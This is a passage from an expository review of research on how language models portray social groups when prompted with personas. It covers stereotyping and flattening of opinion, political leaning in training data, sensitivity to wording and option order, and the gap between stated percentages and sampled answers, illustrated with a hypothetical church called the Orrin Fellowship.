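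Testing four models on six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. For the two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues report no comparable pattern across the four models for Black people, Asian people, Millennials or Baby Boomers. They found no such effect for any group on the annotation tasks.

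When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person asked to imagine being blind might well mention the same thing first. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders dominate the text about White people because White people seldom mention being White, and the text about non-binary people and people with impaired vision because the public often discusses these groups.

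For many identities, however, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by a margin too small to matter. The clearest differences were for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently. The outsiders and the models were also both asked to play someone else. Anyone playing a role may overuse the trait that defines it, so the models' answers could resemble the outsiders' even if the models had learned nothing from outsiders' text. The experiment did not examine the training data, so it can't rule this out.

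The test with names gives the argument more direct support. Texts often carry their author's name but seldom state the author's race. If missing labels are the problem, a prompt with a name should lead the model to draw more on what members themselves have written. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four combinations of race and gender. The answers for Black men and Black women often moved closer to the members' own, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and women, and they can't help with a group like people with impaired vision, whose names don't identify them.

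### Fewer opinions than the group holds

In the same experiment, all four models gave less varied answers than group members did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. Understating the variety of opinion within a group is called *flattening*. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, and one described using both "he" and "they".

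Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as the members' answers. Wang and colleagues tried 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. GPT-4's answers contained as many unusual words as the members' answers only at 1.4, when it produced nonsense, and they were still less varied on the other three measures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety in models' answers to training, which rewards a model for giving the likelier text. This is doubtful, because the same training also rewards a model for giving unpopular opinions their true share of the probability. Post-training is a more plausible cause, since Jang and colleagues found that it narrows a model's answers. The answers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also varied little, even though its developer had left moralising replies out of its training data. This doesn't rule out post-training, because the model still learned from examples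 of an assistant's replies. The second view offers another possible cause, that outsiders may repeat the same few things when they write about a group.

A model can understate the variety of views in a group and still contradict itself. Suppose most writers describe the Orrin Fellowship as either strict or quietly modernising. A model that alternates between these portrayals will give incompatible answers about the shops, but will always leave out the members who would open them only in the afternoon.

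### Results from newer models

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, repeated part of this work on five newer open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They had the models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender, and counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. Typical words were "resilience" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. Descriptions of non-binary people had more of these words and less variety than the others, and descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also did poorly on these measures.

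Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. A Hispanic American reading these texts might suspect that someone outside the group had written them.

Giving the persona a surname reduced the stereotypes and generally made the descriptions more varied. Laying out the prompt as an interview in which the persona had already stated their race and gender had the same effects. Both results fit the second view, because members of a group speak for themselves in interviews. However, some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France instead.

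Lutz and colleagues did not compare the descriptions with real members' and outsiders' writing, so their results confirm the stereotypes and the flattening but don't show whether the models write like members or like outsiders. On survey questions, the models' answers were closest to those of Black Americans and furthest from those of White Americans, which agrees with the poor result for White people in the earlier experiment. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a newer method that selects personas so that their personalities match those of the world's population, and concludes that the method still fails to address misportrayal and flattening.

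### Political text and political answers

If models repeat their training text, the opinions they express should follow the opinions in that text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested this on three families of models whose developers publish the training text. They used other language models to classify large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the text for base models was neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to 1.

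| Text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, first stage of post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
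| Preferred and rejected replies | OLMo 3, second stage of post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

The highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents come from post-training, which uses far less text. In the web text that base models learn from, the ratio never exceeded 2.55. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

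To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and drew 30 answers to every combination at a temperature of 1. That makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. They then calculated a stance score for each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

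stance = (1/n) Σ_j a_j × r_j

Here n is the number of statements on the issue. The value a_j is +1 if agreeing with statement j favours the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes the policy. The value r_j is the model's average response to statement j, from −1 if it always disagrees to +1 if it always agrees. If a model agrees with a statement in 1,620 of its 2,160 answers and disagrees in the other 540, r_j is 0.5.

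A score near zero means that the model wavers, agreeing about as often as it disagrees. It does not mean that the model has a moderate opinion. (When an issue has several statements, steady but opposite answers to different statements can also cancel out.)

Ceron and colleagues scored the documents in a similar way. They subtracted the number opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by the total of both. Across the eight issues, the documents' scores and the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the document collections, and most models also gave inconsistent answers on it. The second view predicts this for a topic on which writers are evenly divided.

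But each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of numbers. Each number summarises a great many documents or answers, so no single answer can be traced to a document, and Ceron and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish causation. The stances in the base models' corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would correlate well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues also prompted the models for their own answers rather than a group's, so the experiment supports the second view only indirectly.

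A better way to separate the first two views is to compare a model's answers with both its training corpus and public opinion on the same questions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 people had answered a survey question on each case. The answers of eight models correlated strongly with the documents in the training corpora but not with the survey. However, only two of the models had been trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues examined, and again no prompt asked what a group believes.

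Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, 2025) trained nine small models from scratch, one for each combination of three model designs and three corpora of equal size. The models then completed sentences from Wikipedia about Americans of different ethnic groups. Those trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, tended to write more positively about every group than Wikipedia did, while those trained on medical literature were generally more neutral. Changing the corpus therefore changed how the same model design portrayed a group, although the experiment measured only tone, not opinions.

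### Members' own writing

One objection to the second view is that members also write about themselves. The *AboutMe* collection includes 2.6 million websites by individuals, and many people on forums begin with "as a nurse" or "as a Catholic". A model doesn't need a label to tell authors apart, as Andreas showed with a small network. A model may therefore have learned how Orrin members write about the day of rest, but a prompt with only the group's name may not bring up that writing.

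Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested this with questions on which American partisans misjudge each other. In the surveys they used, people overestimated how willing the other party's supporters were to undermine democracy. A model that had learned only an outsider's picture of Republicans should therefore make them sound more extreme than they are. Prompts that listed a person's demographic traits failed to reproduce the differences between members' and outsiders' views. When the researchers instead used long first-person interviews written by base models, averaging about 2,500 tokens, as prompts, the distance from human answers fell by up to 87%. This suggests that the corpus contains members' perspectives, but that a model needs much more than a list of demographic traits to adopt one.

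A stricter test is to train a model on a community's own text. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) further trained one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on as many by Republicans. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. Each copy then wrote 1,000 continuations of phrases such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier rated them as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used these ratings to predict which party's supporters had rated each of 30 public figures and groups more highly in a national survey.

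The two copies predicted the right party for 97.33% of the items, averaged over five runs. The larger GPT-3, prompted to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, scored 93.33% with its best wording and about 83% with the other three. With only 30 items, the gap between the two best results is about one item. Searching the tweets for people's surnames and rating the results also scored 93.33%. The copies were partly doing something similar, since about two thirds of the tweets they generated with their best prompt already appeared in the training data. The test also measured only which party liked someone more, not how opinion divided within each party.

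Later work also found that a community's own text contains information that a prompt doesn't supply. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which comments 15 Reddit communities would value. They scored each method by how often it ranked a comment the community valued above one it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method trained on the communities' own data scored 0.74, and the best prompted model scored 0.62. But naming a community can help with broad descriptions. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), naming the community brought Google's Gemini models closer to the overall tone and attitudes of 207 Reddit communities, though most of the improvement disappeared when the models had to predict reactions to individual posts.

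Even a model trained on members' writing can contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues gave the Republican copy of GPT-2 the words "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to the US government scientist who became well known during the Covid-19 pandemic. The three most likely next words were "liar", "joke" and "hero". Outsiders' writing probably didn't cause that conflict, because the web text GPT-2 first learned from ended in 2017, before the pandemic. Republicans did disagree about Fauci at the time, and in the April 2020 survey their average rating of him differed from the Democrats' by only about eight points out of 100.

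## Third view: the answers follow the wording of the question more than the group named

On the third view, a model's answer depends mostly on how the user words the question, and the group's name has little effect. The first two views disagree about whose opinions a model repeats, but both assume that naming a group leads the model to repeat them.

If a model answers yes when asked whether Orrin members want the shops open, and also when asked whether they want the day kept free of trade, it may tend to agree with whatever it is asked. A model with that tendency should also answer yes to both questions about any other church.

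*On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two words, such as "soft" and "determined", in a sentence like "Girls tend to be more soft than boys". If the model had learned a stereotype about girls, swapping "girls" and "boys" should change their relative probability. For RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than today's assistants, the scores before and after the swap had a correlation of 0.95. RoBERTa favored nearly the same words whichever sex the sentence described, partly because some words are more common than others.

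### The order and labels of the options

Researchers usually ask language models survey questions with lettered options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined how the letters affect the answers. They took 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, about topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They put these questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter.

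The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. Among Americans, entropy varies widely between questions. It is high for sex, because about half are female, and low for whether someone gave birth in the past year, because few did. Within any one base model, entropy varied much less between questions, which suggested that something other than the question was influencing the answers.

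Much of it was the letter A. The researchers shuffled the options and measured

A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. A model that attends only to the meaning of the options scores 0, because each option is labelled A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong after post-training as before.

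Averaging over the different orders removes this bias. Suppose a model gives A an 80% probability whether A means yes or no. Its average answer is then 50% yes and 50% no. The base models' averaged answers were similarly almost evenly spread on every question. The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but still weren't close to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

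A model with evenly spread answers will look most similar to whichever groups are most evenly divided, which complicates some of the evidence about whose text a model repeats. Earlier research had found that base models' answers were closest to those of Americans with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' own answers were nearest to an even spread. Pikuliak made a similar check on research that compared Anthropic's Claude with public opinion in many countries and found its answers most similar to those from Western and South American countries. Giving every option the same probability matched the countries slightly better on average than Claude did (0.664 against 0.659).

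The census questions were a hard test, though, because they ask about "this person" and the prompts described no person. An even spread across the options was therefore a defensible answer. Some newer models have the opposite fault. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. They didn't vary the order of the options, so the favoured option may have depended on its position.

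Removing the letters can also change the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it writes in its own words. A model that has to choose between "support" and "oppose" can't reply that the Orrin council and most members disagree, but it could write this in a paragraph.

### Unrelated text before the question

Kovač and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested whether text unrelated to a question can change a model's answer. They gave GPT-3.5 two psychological questionnaires, one on ten personal values, such as tradition and benevolence, and one on six dimensions of culture.

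In one experiment, each question followed a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In another, the question was formatted as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In a third, it followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or gospel. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer and repeated each questionnaire with the options in 50 random orders.

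The topic of conversation and the text format each significantly changed the scores on all ten values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs changed nine of the values and four of the dimensions. For example, the score for indulgence was higher after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar, and the score for benevolence was lower when the question was written as C++ than when it was a chat message. Random sampling can't explain these differences, and option order is an unlikely cause because the options were shuffled. But the prompts asked for the model's own values, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's description of the Orrin Fellowship would change after a chat about chess.

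### Different descriptions of the same person or group

A prompt can name the same group in many ways. Lutz and colleagues took nine kinds of persona prompt from earlier studies, each combining one of three ways of assigning the role ("You are a…", "Think of a…" or an interview) with one of three ways of indicating the group (a surname, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", or labelled categories).

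The wording of the prompt sometimes made a large difference. The larger OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English when the prompt used "Think of a…" with a phrase naming the group, but it wrote all of them in English when an interview gave the same information.

On survey questions, the kind of prompt mattered less. For the model that came closest to human answers, the average distance from those answers ranged from 0.12 to 0.14 across the nine kinds of prompt, and from 0.12 to 0.16 across the eight groups. These distances measure the size of the error but not its direction, so two prompts can have the same average distance and be wrong in opposite directions.

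Huang and Lee found that the same small change in wording can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. In one test, they replaced each survey respondent's family income in dollars with an income bracket. On a question about whether vaccines are safe, the change moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers 0.118 further from the respondents' answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.132 closer. (A distance of 1 means an average move of one step on a five-point scale.) Across this and a similar test, 80% to 95% of the predictions for individuals stayed the same, so rewording did not make the answers arbitrary.

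Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given almost identical answers when Huang and Lee repeated a prompt ten times. Steady answers to one wording therefore don't guarantee steady answers to another wording, or to the same wording later. When Huang and Lee reran their original prompt one to two months afterwards, GPT-5.4-mini's answers about vaccine safety had moved closer to the respondents' answers, and Claude's had moved further away.

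Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared several sources of instability at once. They gave five small open models 41 personas, including a biologist and a religious person, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The models answered as each persona in 48 settings, which combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of posing the question and three temperatures. How the question was posed caused more instability than the temperature or the wording of the persona. The kind of persona had little effect on stability.

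The steadiest model on this measure got fewer than half of the questions right in all 48 settings, counting only those that a persona got right in at least one. The best and worst personas also changed between settings. But these questions had correct answers, and wording may affect a model differently when it reports opinions.

Other research suggests that wording isn't always the largest influence. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewriting the prompt changed scores by up to 13.3 percentage points on a measure of how closely simulated participants behaved like real ones. Changing the design of the simulated participants had a larger effect in all four cases tested. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes the opposite problem, *over-determination*, in which a model treats group membership as a stronger predictor of opinion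 than it is. That study kept the answer options and the persona's attributes in a fixed order, so it couldn't compare the persona's influence with the influence of order.

### Who appears to be asking

The persona in a prompt can also describe the user, rather than the person whose opinion the model gives. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and housing costs. It repeated each request for 100 invented American users of different ages, occupations and backgrounds, and measured how similar the replies were in meaning.

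When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max opened some replies with facts about enforcement and others with geography. The average age was 39 among users who got enforcement first and 21 among those who got geography first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler replies, one of which compared border documents to a library card.

Replies would vary somewhat even for the same user, so Banyas and colleagues also sent each model one request 100 times for one invented user. For 20 of the 25 models, replies to different users varied more than these repeated replies. This was true of only 14 models when the researchers compared just the names of people, organisations and places, so the models often changed the emphasis of a reply more than the names it mentioned.

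The repeated request was about genetically modified food, a topic on which replies to different users were already more alike than average, so the topic may explain part of the difference. The study's requests were also for facts rather than a group's opinions, but a shopkeeper and a council member who ask what Orrin members believe might likewise get different answers.

### Dividing the variation between group and wording

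A researcher has to vary both the wording and the group to find out whether wording matters more. Suppose the town has a second church, the Tarn Assembly. Wording A asks whether members think shops should be free to open on the day of rest, and wording B asks whether members think the day should stay free of trade. The researcher counts "yes" to A and "no" to B as support for opening, and asks about each church equally often in each wording.

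| Support for opening | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin Fellowship | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Tarn Assembly | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Score each answer 1 for support and 0 for opposition. The overall average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It has three parts:

- **Group:** each church's average is 0.05 from the overall average, which gives 0.05² = 0.0025.
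- **Wording:** each wording's average is 0.15 from the overall average, which gives 0.15² = 0.0225.
- **Within cells:** answers to the same question about the same church still vary. The variance in a cell with support p is p(1 − p), and the average over the four cells is (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.21) / 4 = 0.225.

Wording explains nine times as much of the variance as the group does, and changing the wording reverses the majority for both churches. But 90% of the total variance is within cells, where the same prompt gets different answers when a user repeats it. That variance might reflect real disagreement among members, as the first view holds, but this calculation can't test that.

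The group's share is only 1%, but a small share isn't necessarily a mistake. If a perfect survey found 65% support in one church and 35% in another of the same size, membership would explain only 9% of the variance in individual answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that personal attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variance in how annotators label text. A researcher should therefore compare the group's share in the model's answers with its share in a survey of people.

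Averages can also hide an effect of wording. Suppose the figures for the Tarn Assembly were 30% under wording A and 60% under wording B. Both wordings would average 50%, so the variance due to wording would be zero. Yet the Orrin Fellowship would look 40 points more supportive than the Assembly under A and 20 points less supportive under B. The 0.0225 would now be due to the *interaction*, the part of the variance that depends on the combination of group and wording. OLMo 2's switch of language is a real example, because the "Think of a…" prompts had almost no such effect on personas who weren't Hispanic.

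### How many wordings to use

Two wordings are too few for a real study, because either could be unusual. A better design combines every group with many wordings and several orders of the answer options, repeats each combination, and includes prompts that name no group. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) works out how to divide a limited number of questions among personas, wordings and repeats.

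Helm and Priebe asked ten models, playing 100 invented shoppers, whether they would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. The customer's remark about sneakers came in 50 wordings. Helm and Priebe split these into two halves and tested for a difference between them, although both halves were about sneakers. Standard statistical tests should have found a difference about 5% of the time, but in some configurations they found one more than 80% of the time. These tests treat each shopper as independent evidence, whereas a change of wording tends to push many shoppers in the same direction.

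The proposed solution is to average over the personas for each wording and count each wording's average as one independent observation. Adding wordings then helps more than repeating the same ones. In a comparison of sneakers with boots, 50 personas answered 100 times per product on a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. The test detected a preference every time with 20 wordings asked 5 times each, and 49% of the time with 5 wordings asked 20 times each.

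Anyone who adds more wordings has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Helm and Priebe's list for sneakers includes a remark about running shoes, and a shopper could reasonably want one and not the other. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on a similar design for models that rate language learners' replies, treats the choice of acceptable prompts as a substantive decision, not a technical one. It also distinguishes errors that change the ranking of the things rated from errors that shift all the ratings together. A wording that raises support for opening the shops equally in both churches is a problem for a user who wants a percentage, but not for one who only wants to know which church is keener.

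### A crossed experiment on consumer complaints

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a crossed experiment on complaints about US financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers who differed in age, education, social status and the kind of place they lived. Both models were told to keep every fact. Another model, Jev, then gave the probability of each of three outcomes, for all six orders of the options: no action, a remedy without money, or a payment.

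Priest divided up the variation in the probability of a payment among versions of the same complaint:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects common to both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| The combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and random noise | 12% |

The 39% comes mostly from paraphrasing, though it could include persona effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites. The choice of rewriting model alone accounted for nearly 30 times as much variation as the shared persona effects.

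However, the experiment measured decisions, not reports of what a group believes. A writer's age or education shouldn't affect a remedy when the facts are the same, so a small persona share is a good result here, whereas the name of the group ought to matter in a question about its opinions. Jev and the two GPT models that Priest tested also responded strongly to content, since changes to the relevant facts affected their decisions at least 49 times as much as any persona did.

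Average differences between personas were small, but two versions of the same complaint still led to different payment decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites changed a fact, but the disagreements persisted among those in which two other models had found no important change.

### People's answers also depend on wording

Defenders of synthetic respondents can reply that people are inconsistent too. Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions affect answers, and they measure the effect of wording by giving different versions to random halves of a sample. Huang and Lee add that a person may have conflicting thoughts about an issue, or hesitate between two neighbouring options, while the survey records a single choice. If 70% of real Orrin members supported opening under wording A and only 40% under wording B, a model that gave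 the same figures would be describing them accurately.

But models don't always respond to wording as people do. People tend to choose options near the top of a list, whereas the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested tended to choose the option labelled A, even when it wasn't at the top. Kovač and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's values changed more after unrelated text than people's do over years of development. Pikuliak accepts that people can hold contradictory beliefs but considers this rare, whereas a suitable prompt can make a model contradict itself on almost any subject.

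People whose answers shift may also have no opinion, and models seem not to account for this. In Huang and Lee's data, 26% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the three models predicted that answer for between 0% and 5% of them. The same models placed most respondents in the middle of the scale on a question about confidence in federal oversight, so they don't avoid middle answers in general. Huang and Lee suggest that the models assigned positions to people who may not have had any.

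A researcher can give people and a model the same set of wordings to test whether the model shows an ordinary question effect or has no stable answer. If the model has learned how the group responds to questions, its answers should shift in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount. They should stay about the same after changes that people would ignore, such as new letters for the options.

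An average over many wordings is evidence that a model has learned what a group believes only if the average also changes with the question and the group. A model that chooses at random will average 50% support for opening the shops, and so will a model that says yes to everything, if half the questions ask about opening them and half about keeping them closed. The base models' averages failed to change in this way on the census questions. A model that has learned about the Orrin Fellowship should average about 60% support with one set of wordings and again with a new set.

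## Fourth view: the model knows the range of opinion but misreports it when sampled

On the fourth view, the answers a model chooses are a poor guide to what it has learned about a group, although the first three views all judge it by those answers. A model may have learned that Orrin members split 60 to 40 over the shops and still answer "support" every time it has to pick. A researcher should ask the model for percentages or look inside the network to find out what it has learned.

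### Three ways to get a distribution

In their first test, Meister and colleagues told each model how often a biased coin lands heads, then asked it to simulate one flip. The probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" were often far from the bias in the prompt. The models did much better when they wrote 30 flips in a single reply or wrote the probabilities as numbers.

One likely reason is that a model writing 30 flips in one response can adjust each flip to the ones before it. After six heads in seven flips, tails becomes a more plausible continuation. With separate requests, the model can't see the earlier flips, so it has to get the probability right in a single token each time. GPT-4o failed at this in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, returning A in all 200 calls.

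Meister and colleagues then compared the same three methods on survey questions about political attitudes, opinions in different countries and interest in books. The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers, so lower is better. The scores date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

| | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
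|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A guess that gives every option the same percentage would score 0.363. GPT-4's percentages were much closer to people's answers than this guess, but its token probabilities were much further away. A researcher using only the token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 had learned nothing useful about these groups.

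Much of GPT-4's error was overconfidence, because it put nearly all the probability on one or two options. At a higher temperature, GPT-4's distance fell to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's to 0.296, but Llama 3's fell only to 0.469. The GPT models' token probabilities therefore contained much of the same information as the percentages, in an exaggerated form. Raising the temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so it cannot correct a model that ranks the wrong answer first.

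The gap between the first two columns is weaker evidence, because a sample of 30 answers increases the measured distance, and GPT-4's two scores differ by only 0.049.

### Sharp answers and flat percentages

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer open models on the World Values Survey. The most likely answer in the sampled distribution differed from the most likely answer in the stated distribution on 37% of questions. They call the sampled distribution the model's "behavior" and the stated one its "knowledge", which assumes the fourth view is right.

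Yet the stated percentages were hardly better at identifying a country's most common answer. On a scale where an exact match scores 1 and each step away lowers the score, the three models' sampled distributions scored 0.75 to 0.81 and their stated ones 0.77 to 0.81. The stated percentages did better overall because their spread was closer to people's. This supports the claim that a model can report how varied a group's answers are, which is narrower than the claim that it knows what the group thinks.

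Normalised entropy (0 for unanimity, 1 for an even spread) shows the difference. People's answers averaged 0.77, equivalent to a split of about 78 to 22 on a yes-or-no question. The stated percentages were somewhat more even, at 0.83 to 0.87, or roughly 72 to 28. The sampled distributions were less even, at 0.17 to 0.51. At 0.17, a model puts between 97% and 98% of the probability on one answer.

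Nearly even percentages can score well even if the model knows nothing about the group. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B matched their opinions, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The prompt named no country, so the researchers compared the same percentages with every country's opinions. Mongolians are divided almost evenly on many of the questions, and OLMo's percentages were also nearly even.

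The table compares OLMo's score with the score for giving every option the same percentage. A perfect match would be 1.

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's percentages | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Same percentage for every option | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but guessing an even split among the answers would score nearly as well for Mongolia. OLMo's percentages improved on that guess almost four times as much for the United States as for Mongolia.

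Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

mixed = w × sampled + (1 − w) × stated

They choose the weight w so that the mixture usually has the same most likely answer as the sampled distribution. Across six models, the share of questions on which these answers matched rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from people's answers also grew, from 0.288 to 0.338. Under OLMo, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

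The mixture describes the model's behaviour better, but it can describe the group worse. Suppose a model correctly writes that 60% of Orrin members support opening the shops, but gives "support" a probability of only 5% when it has to choose. With w = 0.2, the mixture has 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49% in support. This matches the answer the model usually chooses, but wrongly puts supporters in the minority. The original 60% is the better estimate of what members think.

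### Newer models and the missing variety

Models newer than those of 2024 still choose answers from a narrow range. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting a person's next move in an economic game or their answers to a personality test. For the strongest performers, they divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by that of people's responses, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the responses do.

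The ratio was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over nine tasks. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, had a ratio of 0.93. But Claude Opus 5 came closest to the average human response, missing it by 0.26 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.38 for Centaur. Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at matching whole populations and eighteenth at predicting individuals.

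A low ratio is partly a result of good prediction. Suppose the traits in a prompt explain 9% of the variance in people's answers. The best single guesses for each person then have a standard deviation only 0.3 times that of the real answers, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. A forecaster who makes those guesses may still know how varied people's answers are. Huang and Lee found that changing a prompt to improve predictions for individuals can worsen the match with the whole distribution.

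A model that always picks the most likely answer may be treating a request to simulate someone as a request for its best guess. *BehaviorBench* can't show whether this is happening because it didn't compare the models' predictions with stated percentages.

### How post-training narrows the answers

A base model and its post-trained version share the same early training, so comparing them shows what post-training changed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. To measure the sampled distribution, they had each model answer as an interviewee in its own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options, so a preference for the letter A couldn't affect the result. They also asked each model for percentages.

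The table shows the average total variation distance over seven prompts. Six named a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and one named none.

| | Stated percentages | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
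| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | – |
| Same percentage for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made the sampled answers worse in all three pairs and the percentages better in two. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the wording of the post-trained models' answers was 8 to 14 times as repetitive as the base models', so a high temperature doesn't restore the lost variety. The base models' sampled answers were about as far from people's as an even spread. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, under which an answer near the right option is a smaller error.

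Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, whereas base models showed about 70% of the real differences. A habit of picking each group's likeliest answer could produce this exaggeration. If 60% of Orrin members and 45% of Tarn Assembly members support opening the shops, the real gap is 15 points. A model that always gives the majority view for each church turns it into a gap of 100 points. In that case flattening within each church and over-determination between them have the same cause. (The same habit would hide a gap between 60% and 90%, because both churches would answer "support".)

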